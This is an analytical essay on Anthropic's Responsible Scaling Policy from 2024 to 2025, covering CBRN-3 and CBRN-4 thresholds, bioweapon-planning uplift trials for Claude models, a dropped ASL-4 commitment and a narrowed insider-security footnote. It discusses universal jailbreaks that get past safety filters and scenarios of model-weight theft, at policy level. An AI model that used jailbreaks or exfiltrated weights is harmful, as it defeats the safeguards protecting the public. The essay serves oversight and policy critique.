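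Stein-Perlman was more worried about who would apply the vague wording. He accepted that exact safeguards were hard to specify in advance, but thought this made the decision procedure extremely important, and that procedure was little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. The policy therefore failed what he called the "LeCun test", after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is skeptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be good enough if adopted by another company whose leaders did not take the danger seriously. He suggested strong external audits.

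An Anthropic employee replied that no outside organization could currently carry out such an audit, and that the idea seemed "a fabricated option". Stein-Perlman answered that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was interested in trying but had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Someone from METR then said that it had limited staff and could not promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading company. But the bigger obstacle, they said, was companies' willingness to share access and information, especially for lighter work such as reviewing a company's testing plans or placing an observer inside it. So full audits may not have been possible in 2024, but Anthropic could have committed to a more limited outside review instead of relying only on its own judgment.

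The two sides came closer to agreeing on elicitation. Anthropic had said there was little risk that its earlier tests had substantially underestimated its models. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, since Anthropic had also admitted leaving out basic techniques. The stress-testing employee conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but said the point was that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across. Stein-Perlman had already accepted this. The argument works only while models are far below a threshold, and Anthropic's models would soon be closer.

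He also noticed a gap in the schedule. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months of improvements had built up since the last full assessment. If it checked every two months, it might look after five and a half months, find that no assessment was due, and not look again until seven and a half months had passed.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), published two months after version 2.0, an independent panel gave Anthropic a D+ for its safety framework. This was the highest grade in the category among the six companies assessed, three of which received an F.

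Another complaint was that the highest thresholds were undefined. Anthropic had written that it was still working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* cites as an example of this problem. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post suspected, correctly, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic kept a weaker commitment to assess any model that passed an ASL-3 threshold against "the forthcoming Capability Thresholds" for ASL-4 before deploying it. This implied that Anthropic would have to write those thresholds before releasing such a model, though it could continue training in the meantime.

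### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after what it called its most rigorous evaluation so far. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which retells a TIME magazine investigation, describes staff spending hours over results suggesting that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They were still unsure afterward, and Anthropic delayed the release by ten days. This second-hand account fits Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, in which the company wrote that the first results "revealed complex patterns". The testing and stress-testing teams therefore had several rounds of criticism and revision instead of the usual one.

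Anthropic tested six versions of the model from different points in its development and gave decision-makers the highest scores any version achieved. It ran its own tests only for biological weapons and relied on analysis by the British and American AI safety institutes for chemical risks. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency that shared only high-level results. Because the threshold covers all four kinds of weapon, the case that the model had not reached it depended partly on outside evidence that Anthropic could not fully see.

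The most direct test of uplift was a pair of controlled trials, one with Anthropic employees and one with people from Sepal, an outside company. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of the model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

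The Sepal participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27% without the model and 57% with it, and one employee who used it scored 91%. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times in both trials. No participant in either group wrote a convincing plan that was free of critical failures.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 80% in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. It also worked out limits for real-world uplift. It considered 2.8 times or less acceptable and thought 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. These figures were the closest it had come to publicly defining "significantly". It applied similar limits to the written plans as a precaution, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out.

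The uplift figures are hard to apply to the trial's scores. With a control group at 24%, an uplift of 5 times would have required the other group to score 120%, which is impossible. The limit of 2.8 times was reachable, and would have required scores of about 67% from the Sepal participants and 76% from the employees. A doubled score also does not mean that an attack is twice as likely to succeed, since one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan.

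The other biological tests gave mixed results.

| Test | What would point to ASL-3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning by experts over three days | A finding that release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk | No such finding, because the model still made critical errors |
| Long, multi-step virology tasks | Above 80%, while a score below 50% would rule it out | 69.7% |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
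| Virology questions with images | Consistent expert-level performance in every subfield | Above the human baseline |
| Laboratory skills | Human level or better on all four parts | Too easy to be of further use for ruling out ASL-3 |

The multi-step tasks were inconclusive, and Anthropic no longer accepted the laboratory test as evidence that a model was safe. Its case that the model had not reached the threshold therefore depended heavily on the critical errors that experts and graders found. Anthropic acknowledged that the model gave better advice at key steps, made fewer mistakes at critical steps and solved complex problems faster, but concluded that the total uplift was still limited and that the model was "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds".

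This conclusion is reasonable under the main table's wording, since a model that can't get people through the whole process has not helped them create and deploy a weapon. It is weaker under Appendix C. The trial dealt with acquisition, and doubling beginners' scores on an acquisition plan could count as significant help with "obtaining" a weapon. The trial also provided little evidence about help with deployment alone.

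Anthropic was unsure how well any written test predicted what people could do in a laboratory. Many experts think beginners would lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from text, but some told Anthropic that this barrier might be overstated. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. The trial found no uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many believed. With so few people and such simple tasks, the trial is weak evidence in either direction.

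Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 safeguards and sped up work on filters and monitoring for dangerous uses. The post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* described the outcome as "Still ASL-2, but with better evaluations this time". It noted that Anthropic had tested the model during development and without its refusals. The following month, *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) said that models were showing "early warning" signs, including expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but still fell short of Anthropic's thresholds.

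In the system card, Anthropic also saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". This suggests that "sufficiently far away" meant less than one generation, though it is consistent with Anthropic's decision, which concerned only the current model. The next model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When Anthropic made the prediction, it had promised to check a model that crossed the CBRN-3 threshold against the ASL-4 thresholds, but it had not yet published them.

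## March 2025: the names CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, and a threshold for state programs

In version 2.1 of its RSP, which took effect on March 31, 2025, Anthropic named its existing CBRN threshold CBRN-3 and added a second, CBRN-4, for models that could help state weapons programs.

The wording of the CBRN-3 definition did not change, including the conflict between "and" in the main table and "or" in Appendix C. Anthropic had said it would aim to clarify any unintentional ambiguity in its next update, so it either had not noticed this conflict or did not think it mattered.

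CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 concern help to different people, although the labels suggest two points on one scale. A model excellent at original research but poor at guiding beginners could reach CBRN-4 without reaching CBRN-3. The policy allows for this, because reaching a threshold can move a model straight from ASL-2 to ASL-4 safeguards.

### Help to a state program

Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as the ability to "substantially uplift" the CBRN weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams. It gave three examples of such uplift: "novel weapons design, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatic reduction in technical barriers".

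Two of the CBRN-4 examples, faster work and new designs, restore parts of the 2023 misuse trigger that version 2.0 had dropped. Under CBRN-4, they count only when they help a state.

Anthropic put no figures on the examples. If a model's help cut a program's time to develop a weapon from ten years to eight, people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a substantial acceleration. The novel design example has no qualifier, so a single new design might be enough, even if it was no better than existing weapons.

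The acceleration example could also cover a model that is not especially capable at weapons work. Much of the work in a state program is ordinary science, such as planning experiments and analyzing results, so a model that doubled the speed of research in general would probably speed up a weapons program too.

Unlike CBRN-3, CBRN-4 has no time limit and no baseline. CBRN-3's baseline, the internet of 2023, would suit a state poorly because a state may have classified data and its own experts. But without any baseline, it is unclear what the uplift should be measured from. CBRN-4 also covers only "development capabilities", whereas CBRN-3 includes obtaining and deploying weapons. Help with using an existing weapon would therefore count under CBRN-4 only if "development" is read broadly.

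Anthropic also did not explain what makes a program "moderately resourced". The phrase leaves out the richest programs, presumably because they can already do most of what a model would help with. This makes sense for acceleration and technical barriers, but less sense for novel design, because a completely new kind of weapon could be useful even to the most advanced program.

### The working definition

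At the time, Anthropic defined CBRN-4 more concretely in Appendix C as helping a team "with skills equivalent to entry-level PhD biologists" to "approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team".

This gives testers a starting point and an end point. They could recruit recent PhDs, give them a model and judge their work against what a first-rate program would produce. The end point is difficult to test because state bioweapons programs are secret, which leaves little to compare the work with, and because testers can't ask anyone to build a weapon. They would have to rely on experts' opinions of written plans or on harmless substitute tasks.

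The working definition also doesn't fit the main one very well. It covers only biological weapons, one of the four kinds in the main definition, and it starts with junior scientists, who don't have to work for a state, rather than with state programs that already have expert teams.

Suppose experts could rate a team's ability to develop biological weapons from 0 to 100. A team of new PhDs scores 30, a moderately resourced state program scores 60 and a world-class program scores 90. A model raises the state program to 80 by solving problems that the program's experts couldn't, but it raises the new PhDs only to 50 because they can't make good use of its advice. The model meets the main definition because it has substantially helped the state program, but it doesn't meet the working definition because the new PhDs are still far from world-class.

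The reverse is unlikely, because a state program could almost certainly do at least as well with a model that raised the new PhDs to 85. The working definition is therefore harder to meet in biology. If Anthropic tested only against it, the company could rule out CBRN-4 for a model that already gave a state program a great deal of help.

The mismatch is greater for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the working definition doesn't cover. Read literally, the appendix restricts CBRN-4 to biology, so a model that halved the time a state needed to build a nuclear weapon would not reach the threshold. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, since "CBRN" appears in both the label and the main definition. It may have written the working definition for the risk it tested most. Anthropic left both definitions unchanged in version 2.2, the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4.

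### Four kinds of actor

The wording of the two thresholds applies differently to four kinds of people who might misuse a model.

| Actor | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4, main definition | CBRN-4, working definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a science degree | Yes | No | No |
| Trained specialist with no state behind them | No, because CBRN-3 assumes no specialized expertise | No | Only as part of a team that the model makes nearly world-class |
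| Team of new PhD biologists | No, for the same reason | Only if they work for a state program | Yes |
| Established state program | No | Yes, if it is moderately resourced | No, although a world-class program is the standard of comparison |

Trained specialists are the hardest to place. A microbiologist with ten years of laboratory experience who joins a terrorist group, for example, has too much expertise for CBRN-3 but isn't part of a state program, the focus of CBRN-4. The working definition might include a group with several such members, but only if the model made them roughly as capable as a world-class state program. A model could give them a good chance of killing thousands of people without making them nearly that capable.

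So the specialist falls between the two thresholds. Stein-Perlman had already suggested that version 2.0 might not cover moderately sophisticated non-state attackers, and the new CBRN-4 threshold did not cover them either.

How much this matters depends partly on how many specialists and novices would attempt an attack. Suppose an attack has four steps. A science graduate has a 20% chance of completing each step alone and 50% with a model, so the chance of completing all four rises from about 0.2% to about 6%. A specialist has a 90% chance of completing each of three steps alone but only 10% for the fourth, which the model raises to 60%. The specialist's overall chance rises from about 7% to about 44%.

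The model multiplies the graduate's chances by far more than the specialist's, but it raises the specialist's chances by about 36 percentage points and the graduate's by only about 6. Helping one specialist therefore adds about as much risk as helping six graduates. Anthropic's focus on novices makes sense if many more novices than specialists would try, which was its original argument for the threshold. It makes less sense if most people determined enough to try would get some training first.

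The gap matters less once a model has ASL-3 safeguards, because the ASL-3 Deployment Standard must withstand attackers with "realistic access levels and resources", which would include specialists, and the ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft by terrorist groups. The greater danger is a model that helps specialists a lot but novices only a little. Neither definition would require stronger safeguards for it, although Anthropic's confidential list of CBRN capabilities might.

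CBRN-4 also leaves out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In 2023, Anthropic had left both these groups and states to higher ASLs, but the main definition of CBRN-4 mentions only states.

This omission weakens the case for the ASL-3 Security Standard, which does not cover theft by these groups or by states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic justified leaving them out by saying that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm", but it published no threshold for that testing until version 2.1, when CBRN-4 provided one for CBRN weapons. Ruling out CBRN-4 still doesn't fully justify ASL-3 security, because a model that does not substantially help a moderately resourced program might meaningfully help a richer state or one of the ten groups.

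### The unwritten ASL-4 safeguards

The policy describes the safeguards for CBRN-3 over several pages. For CBRN-4, Anthropic wrote only that it expected the threshold to require the ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, which it planned to explain in a future update. The policy's only description of either standard is in the entry for AI R&D-5, a threshold for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic wrote there that ASL-4 security would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

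Version 1.0, published in 2023, had given more detail. It sketched ASL-4 security that would make stealing a model prohibitively expensive for a state, even with help from a significant number of employees and from the model itself. It also proposed automatic alarms that would trigger a shutdown, and external audits to verify the safeguards. Anthropic called all this a guess, but wanted to start preparing early because the security would probably need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". Versions 2.0 and 2.1 omit the sketch. Anthropic may have continued the work privately, but outsiders had no published standard for judging its progress.

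Version 2.1 committed Anthropic to describing the safeguards for every threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest "before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold". This deadline is hard to apply to training, because Anthropic has to test a model to learn whether it has reached a threshold, and it can only do that after at least some of the training is done.

The missing safeguards also made the CBRN-4 test results much more important. The policy let Anthropic deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below every threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to be adequate, or if it had ASL-3 safeguards and was far enough below any threshold that would require more. If Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-4, the model would meet neither condition, and there would be no ASL-4 safeguards to apply. The instructions for interim measures would not help, since Anthropic had written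 them only for models that needed ASL-3.

On a strict reading, the policy would have required Anthropic to hold such a model back until it had written and built the ASL-4 safeguards. This rule was cautious, but it also gave the company a strong commercial reason to conclude that CBRN-4 was still far away, and the chief executive was one of the two people who made that decision.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise about ASL-4

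In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 capabilities and have the tests ready before further training. It also committed more broadly to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This broader commitment arguably included safeguards, because Anthropic explained in a footnote that an ASL primarily meant a set of safety measures.

Version 2.0 kept only the weaker commitment to check a model against ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it, with no promise to define the tests in advance. Anthropic did not mention this change in the version 2.0 changelog, although it said the changelog described the most notable changes.

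Anthropic wrote in the changelog for version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models, where N stands for any level. It had already dropped the part of the promise about evaluations in October 2024, though the changelog makes it look as if the promise had lasted until March 2025.

Anthropic said the commitment would add unnecessary complexity because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

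The explanation is partly convincing. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4, so no single "next level" covered all the next dangers any longer. But Anthropic could have dropped the levels and kept the tests, for example by promising to publish warning tests whenever it added a threshold. A better argument would have been that version 2.0 had already given up fixed tests for the nearer thresholds because they went out of date too quickly, so it would have been odd to keep them only for the more distant ones.

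The replacement is also weaker on timing. Anthropic would add any new thresholds "in parallel with" moving a model to stronger safeguards, so it might write a threshold only after it had a model that could be close to reaching it. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have written the threshold and its tests first.

### The dispute in May 2025

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, the AI newsletter Obsolete published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which accused the company of breaking the promise. The article argued that Anthropic had an ASL-3 model but still had not publicly defined ASL-4. It also criticized Anthropic's web page on the policy's history for not clearly reporting the change.

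An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The spokesperson said that since October 2024, ASLs had referred to increasingly strict safeguards and had not required Anthropic to define future standards in advance. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Hubinger, who led Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team but was giving his own views, made the same point more forcefully online. He said the claim that ASL-4 was undefined was false, and that the policy "clearly specified" the thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. He added that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release and found that it was not ASL-4.

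Obsolete updated the article with Anthropic's response but kept its main objection. The 2023 promise had covered both capability thresholds and warning sign evaluations, but the current policy contained only the thresholds.

As Anthropic said, it had published a CBRN threshold beyond ASL-3 before it released Claude Opus 4. This met the weaker promise in version 2.0 and served part of the original purpose, which was to set the next limit before a model could reach it. Hubinger's second example was mistaken, because the threshold that required ASL-4 security was AI R&D-5, not AI R&D-4. AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals.

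Obsolete was right that thresholds are not evaluations. In the policy's glossary, Anthropic defines evaluations separately, as tests that give early warning when a model is approaching a threshold. The tests that Hubinger mentioned show that Anthropic had evaluations for CBRN-4 by the time it released the model, but not that it had defined them before it continued training, as it had promised in 2023 to do.

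Whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4 depends on what the term means. In 2023, it could mean either a set of safeguards or a model with certain abilities, and CBRN-4 describes some of those abilities. Since version 2.0, it has meant only the safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet described. The article's claim was therefore correct under the terminology the spokesperson relied on.

The word "quietly" is only partly fair. On its web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned its new commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but not the old commitment this replaced. But Anthropic did disclose the change in the changelog at the end of the policy, and Obsolete later added that it was also discussed in a document linked from the web page. Anthropic's October 2024 omission is harder to defend, because it removed the promise about evaluations without recording the removal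 in the changelog.

The article also questioned the value of a commitment that a company can withdraw without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy "at any time", and pointed out that the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Obsolete doubted that this arrangement was working well. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total.

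The approval process makes it harder for one executive to rewrite the policy alone, and it ensures that Anthropic publishes the new text. But it doesn't prevent the company from withdrawing a promise just before it would take effect. Less than two months before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced that it was dropping this promise. It had already predicted in February that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards.

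## May 2025: version 2.2 narrows the security required at CBRN-3

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. The new version changed a footnote to the ASL-3 Security Standard, one of the two sets of safeguards that CBRN-3 requires. Under the change, a model that reached CBRN-3 needed less protection against theft by Anthropic's own staff. The wording of CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 stayed as it had been in March.

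### The footnote before and after

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Its list of attackers includes "internal employees", and the footnote specifies the extent of that protection. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

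| | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Basic insider | no definition | someone without "persistent or time-limited access" to the systems that handle the weights |
| Sophisticated insider | no definition | someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems |

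Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. A new engineer who can request an hour on a machine that runs Claude is a sophisticated insider, and an expert hacker in the finance department is a basic one. The two definitions overlap for an employee who could request access but hasn't, though Anthropic presumably meant to count that person as sophisticated.

The change made little difference for insiders working for a state, because the main text of both versions excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, including through "insider compromise". It mattered more for employees who act for themselves or for a non-state group. For example, Anthropic's promise in March to guard against most insider risk covered an engineer who sells the weights to criminals, but the May version no longer covered that case.

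The full scope of the standard under version 2.2 is as follows.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, who hack for political ends | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| Criminal hackers and organized cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| Terrorist organizations | Employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
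| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees without such access | |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

In practice, Anthropic did more about insiders than the footnote requires. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic also introduced limits, which it called preliminary, on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, these limits would make them slow to steal and give security staff a chance to notice.

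Both measures would hinder a sophisticated insider. But the standard no longer covers such insiders, so Anthropic could weaken the measures without breaking its policy, as long as it stayed highly protected against the attackers the standard still covers.

### Why Anthropic thought theft by insiders mattered little

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. They are very short, but the argument seems to have four steps:

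1. CBRN-3 is about help to people with basic technical training. Any one of them is unlikely to succeed, so most of the danger comes from large numbers of people having an unguarded model.
2. A universal jailbreak is more likely to give them one than theft is. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its protections, and a universal one works reliably on many different requests.
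3. Only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights.
4. These employees therefore don't significantly affect the risk, and the standard doesn't need to cover them.

The second step is plausible. A jailbreak is text, so anyone with an account can copy one from a website and use it. Stolen weights are harder to use, because running a large model takes expensive hardware and some skill. Anthropic also reported that outside testers had found a small number of jailbreaks that might get past its new filters.

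The same report, however, describes theft as a serious route to misuse. A weapons project takes a long time and requires repeated help, which stolen weights would make possible by allowing "persistent and unfettered access." A person with stolen weights may therefore be more dangerous than a person with a jailbreak. This doesn't contradict the changelog, which is about how many people would get access.

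### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented. They show only how the argument depends on what a thief does with the model.

| Event | Chance in a year | Malicious beginners who get an unguarded model | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak spreads until Anthropic fixes it | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| An insider steals the weights and shares them with a small group | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
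| An insider steals the weights and they end up online | 1% | 2,000 | 20 |

If thieves always keep the model within a small group, insider theft adds only 0.25% to the risk from jailbreaks, and Anthropic's argument holds easily. Insider theft adds as much risk as jailbreaks do if the weights always end up online, and about a tenth as much if one theft in ten puts them there.

A published model has many more users because Anthropic can't take it back. The company aims to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but it can't do this for a copy that other people run. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to the ASL-3 Deployment Standard that its safeguards might be unable to pass their tests "if weights are released". The danger from a published copy would fade only when anyone could download an equally capable model.

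AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar objection in his short online posts, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He argued that as models become more valuable, people will have other reasons to steal them, and a model stolen for money could still spread widely. Better techniques for getting results out of the stolen model would then increase the risk further.

Anthropic's case for ignoring insiders also gets weaker as its filters improve. Theft looks unimportant partly because jailbreaks are likely, but the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is supposed to make them unlikely. If better filters cut the chance of a jailbreak in the example from 20% to 2%, the expected number of people who get an unguarded model that way falls from 20 to 2. Insider theft would then be as important as jailbreaks, even if only one theft in ten led to publication.

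So the argument is reasonable for a theft that stays secret, but it also depends on publication being very unlikely, which Anthropic doesn't claim in the changelog.

### Why the standard excludes state attackers

Anthropic had a different reason for leaving out targeted attacks by states and the best-resourced non-state groups. It expected further testing to show that the model would not help them much. For CBRN weapons, that means ruling out CBRN-4, so ASL-3 security is adequate only as long as Anthropic can rule it out. If it couldn't, a state would have a good reason to steal the model, and ASL-3 security isn't meant to stop a state.

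This reasoning can't justify excluding insiders, because an employee might sell the weights to a terrorist organization, which could benefit from a model far below CBRN-4. Anthropic needed the separate argument about jailbreaks to cover such cases.

It also considers only what a state could do with the model itself. A state that stole Claude to copy Anthropic's technology, with no interest in weapons, might then pass the weights to an allied armed group or lose them to other hackers. Ruling out CBRN-4 doesn't show that either outcome would be harmless.

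Greenblatt pointed out that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model between the two thresholds, including one just short of CBRN-4. He thought substantial help to a state program was an extremely high bar. A model just below it could be much more useful to terrorists than Claude Opus 4, but the policy would require no better protection against theft.

### Criticism of the timing

Greenblatt published his criticism on May 23, the day after Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections. He welcomed the protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements".

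Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had broken its policy before it changed the footnote. The policy required ASL-3 security, or equally strong temporary measures, as soon as Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached CBRN-3. He asked why Anthropic lowered the standard in May if its security already met the March version. He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the older standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Or it might not have decided until after May 14 that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, though he hoped not, since the decision would then have come about a week before the release.

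The suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The dates give it some support. After it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not they proved necessary. So when it revised the policy on March 31, it knew it would soon have to meet the standard, and it left the footnote unchanged. In the changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic explained why it considered the new scope sufficient, but not what had changed in the six weeks since the March revision.

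Greenblatt also questioned whether the change was small. Anthropic hadn't explained what "systems that process model weights" were or how many employees could get access to them, and he guessed that a large share of the technical staff might. If so, he doubted that Anthropic could still be highly protected against organized cybercrime groups, which often break into companies by hacking an employee's account. Anthropic could answer that a criminal using a stolen account is still an outside attacker, whom the standard covers. It also designed its two-person approval rule partly to make one compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

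He also worried about the effect on internal criticism. Employees can judge a company's security by imagining how they would steal the weights. If the standard doesn't require protection against employees, they may find it harder to argue that Anthropic is failing to meet the standard.

Greenblatt's conclusions were milder than his opening. He had some sympathy for the view that security isn't very important at CBRN-3, and he didn't think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a big problem in itself. He was more concerned about AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, which requires the same security as CBRN-3. He also thought that most other AI companies had worse safety policies.

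Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates, where it linked to a marked-up copy of the changes. Garrison Lovely disagreed that the revision was minor. In a comment under his Obsolete article about Anthropic's abandoned promise to define ASL-4, he called the security change the "more significant walkback" of the two.

### Who counts as an insider

A dispute in November 2025 showed that even people at Anthropic were unsure what the new footnote meant. The security standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, and Claude runs in data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines, and that the team could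 then extract the weights without much difficulty. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy.

He thought this was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He objected to the gap between what the policy promised and what Anthropic seemed able to do, but he didn't think the company's choice was especially reckless.

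Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 14 change dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the attack was out of scope. He took "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorized access.

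Habryka thought almost nobody outside Anthropic would read the word that way. As he understood Karnofsky's definition, the policy excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed it excluded 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought the true number of outsiders was much lower, because few people at the partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

The footnote, however, refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, which many more people may have. When Habryka pointed this out, Karnofsky wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the footnote was worded as it was. On his narrower reading, data center staff who can reach the machines but aren't authorized to access the weights are still in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though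 he said he didn't know all the details. Habryka doubted it, and they did not settle the question.

Karnofsky also said he was mainly worried about individual terrorists or small groups, and believed that security at this level only had to keep out "most opportunistic attackers." Anthropic uses almost the same words in the policy to describe ASL-2 security, the weaker standard that applied before. In its announcement of the new protections, by contrast, Anthropic described ASL-3 as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. If Karnofsky was right about the threat, CBRN-3 may never have needed much more than ASL-2 security, and Anthropic had promised more than it thought necessary. He said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording.

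## May 2025: why Claude Opus 4 was treated as if it had reached CBRN-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under ASL-3 safeguards, its first use of them for any model. In the system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, but it had not found that the model had done so. It ruled out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4, and CBRN-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time under ASL-2 safeguards. The card loosely calls the CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds "ASL-3" and "ASL-4".

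### A precaution that the policy required

Version 2.2 of the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. Anthropic concluded that it could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so the policy required the ASL-3 safeguards. In its announcement, Anthropic described them as a precaution and wrote that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was.

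However, Anthropic had decided after Claude 3.7 Sonnet to protect its next most advanced model more strongly in any case. Its report on the new safeguards explained that it wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and wanted to start early because it expected to improve them through use. The test results for Claude Opus 4 therefore confirmed a decision that Anthropic had largely made already. The tests mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4 because Anthropic had made no such decision about that model.

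In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, published in TIME, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan also said that Anthropic's modeling suggested the model might be able to help someone make a pathogen that could start a pandemic. The statements are compatible, but readers who saw only the second could easily have thought that Anthropic had found the model was over the threshold.

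Anthropic was still testing Claude Opus 4 when it released the model. It explained that as models get closer to a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have reached it. Anthropic might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below CBRN-3, but it would need to make the convincing case that it had been unable to make in May. Anthropic was still applying the protections in September 2025.

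The decision followed the policy's usual procedure. Anthropic tested several versions of each model, some without safety training, and included every version's scores in the Capability Report for the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who then made the decision.

### The trial on acquisition plans

The most direct evidence of uplift came from repeating the trial Anthropic had run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This time Anthropic recruited all the participants through two outside companies, SepalAI and Mercor. They worked in groups of eight to ten for up to two days. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had one of the new Claude models without its safeguards. Deloitte again graded the plans.

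| Group | Average score | Gain over control | Uplift worked from the published scores | Uplift Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 42 ÷ 25 = 1.68 times | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 63 ÷ 25 = 2.52 times | 2.53 times |

The small differences in the last two columns presumably come from rounding. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained at least one critical failure.

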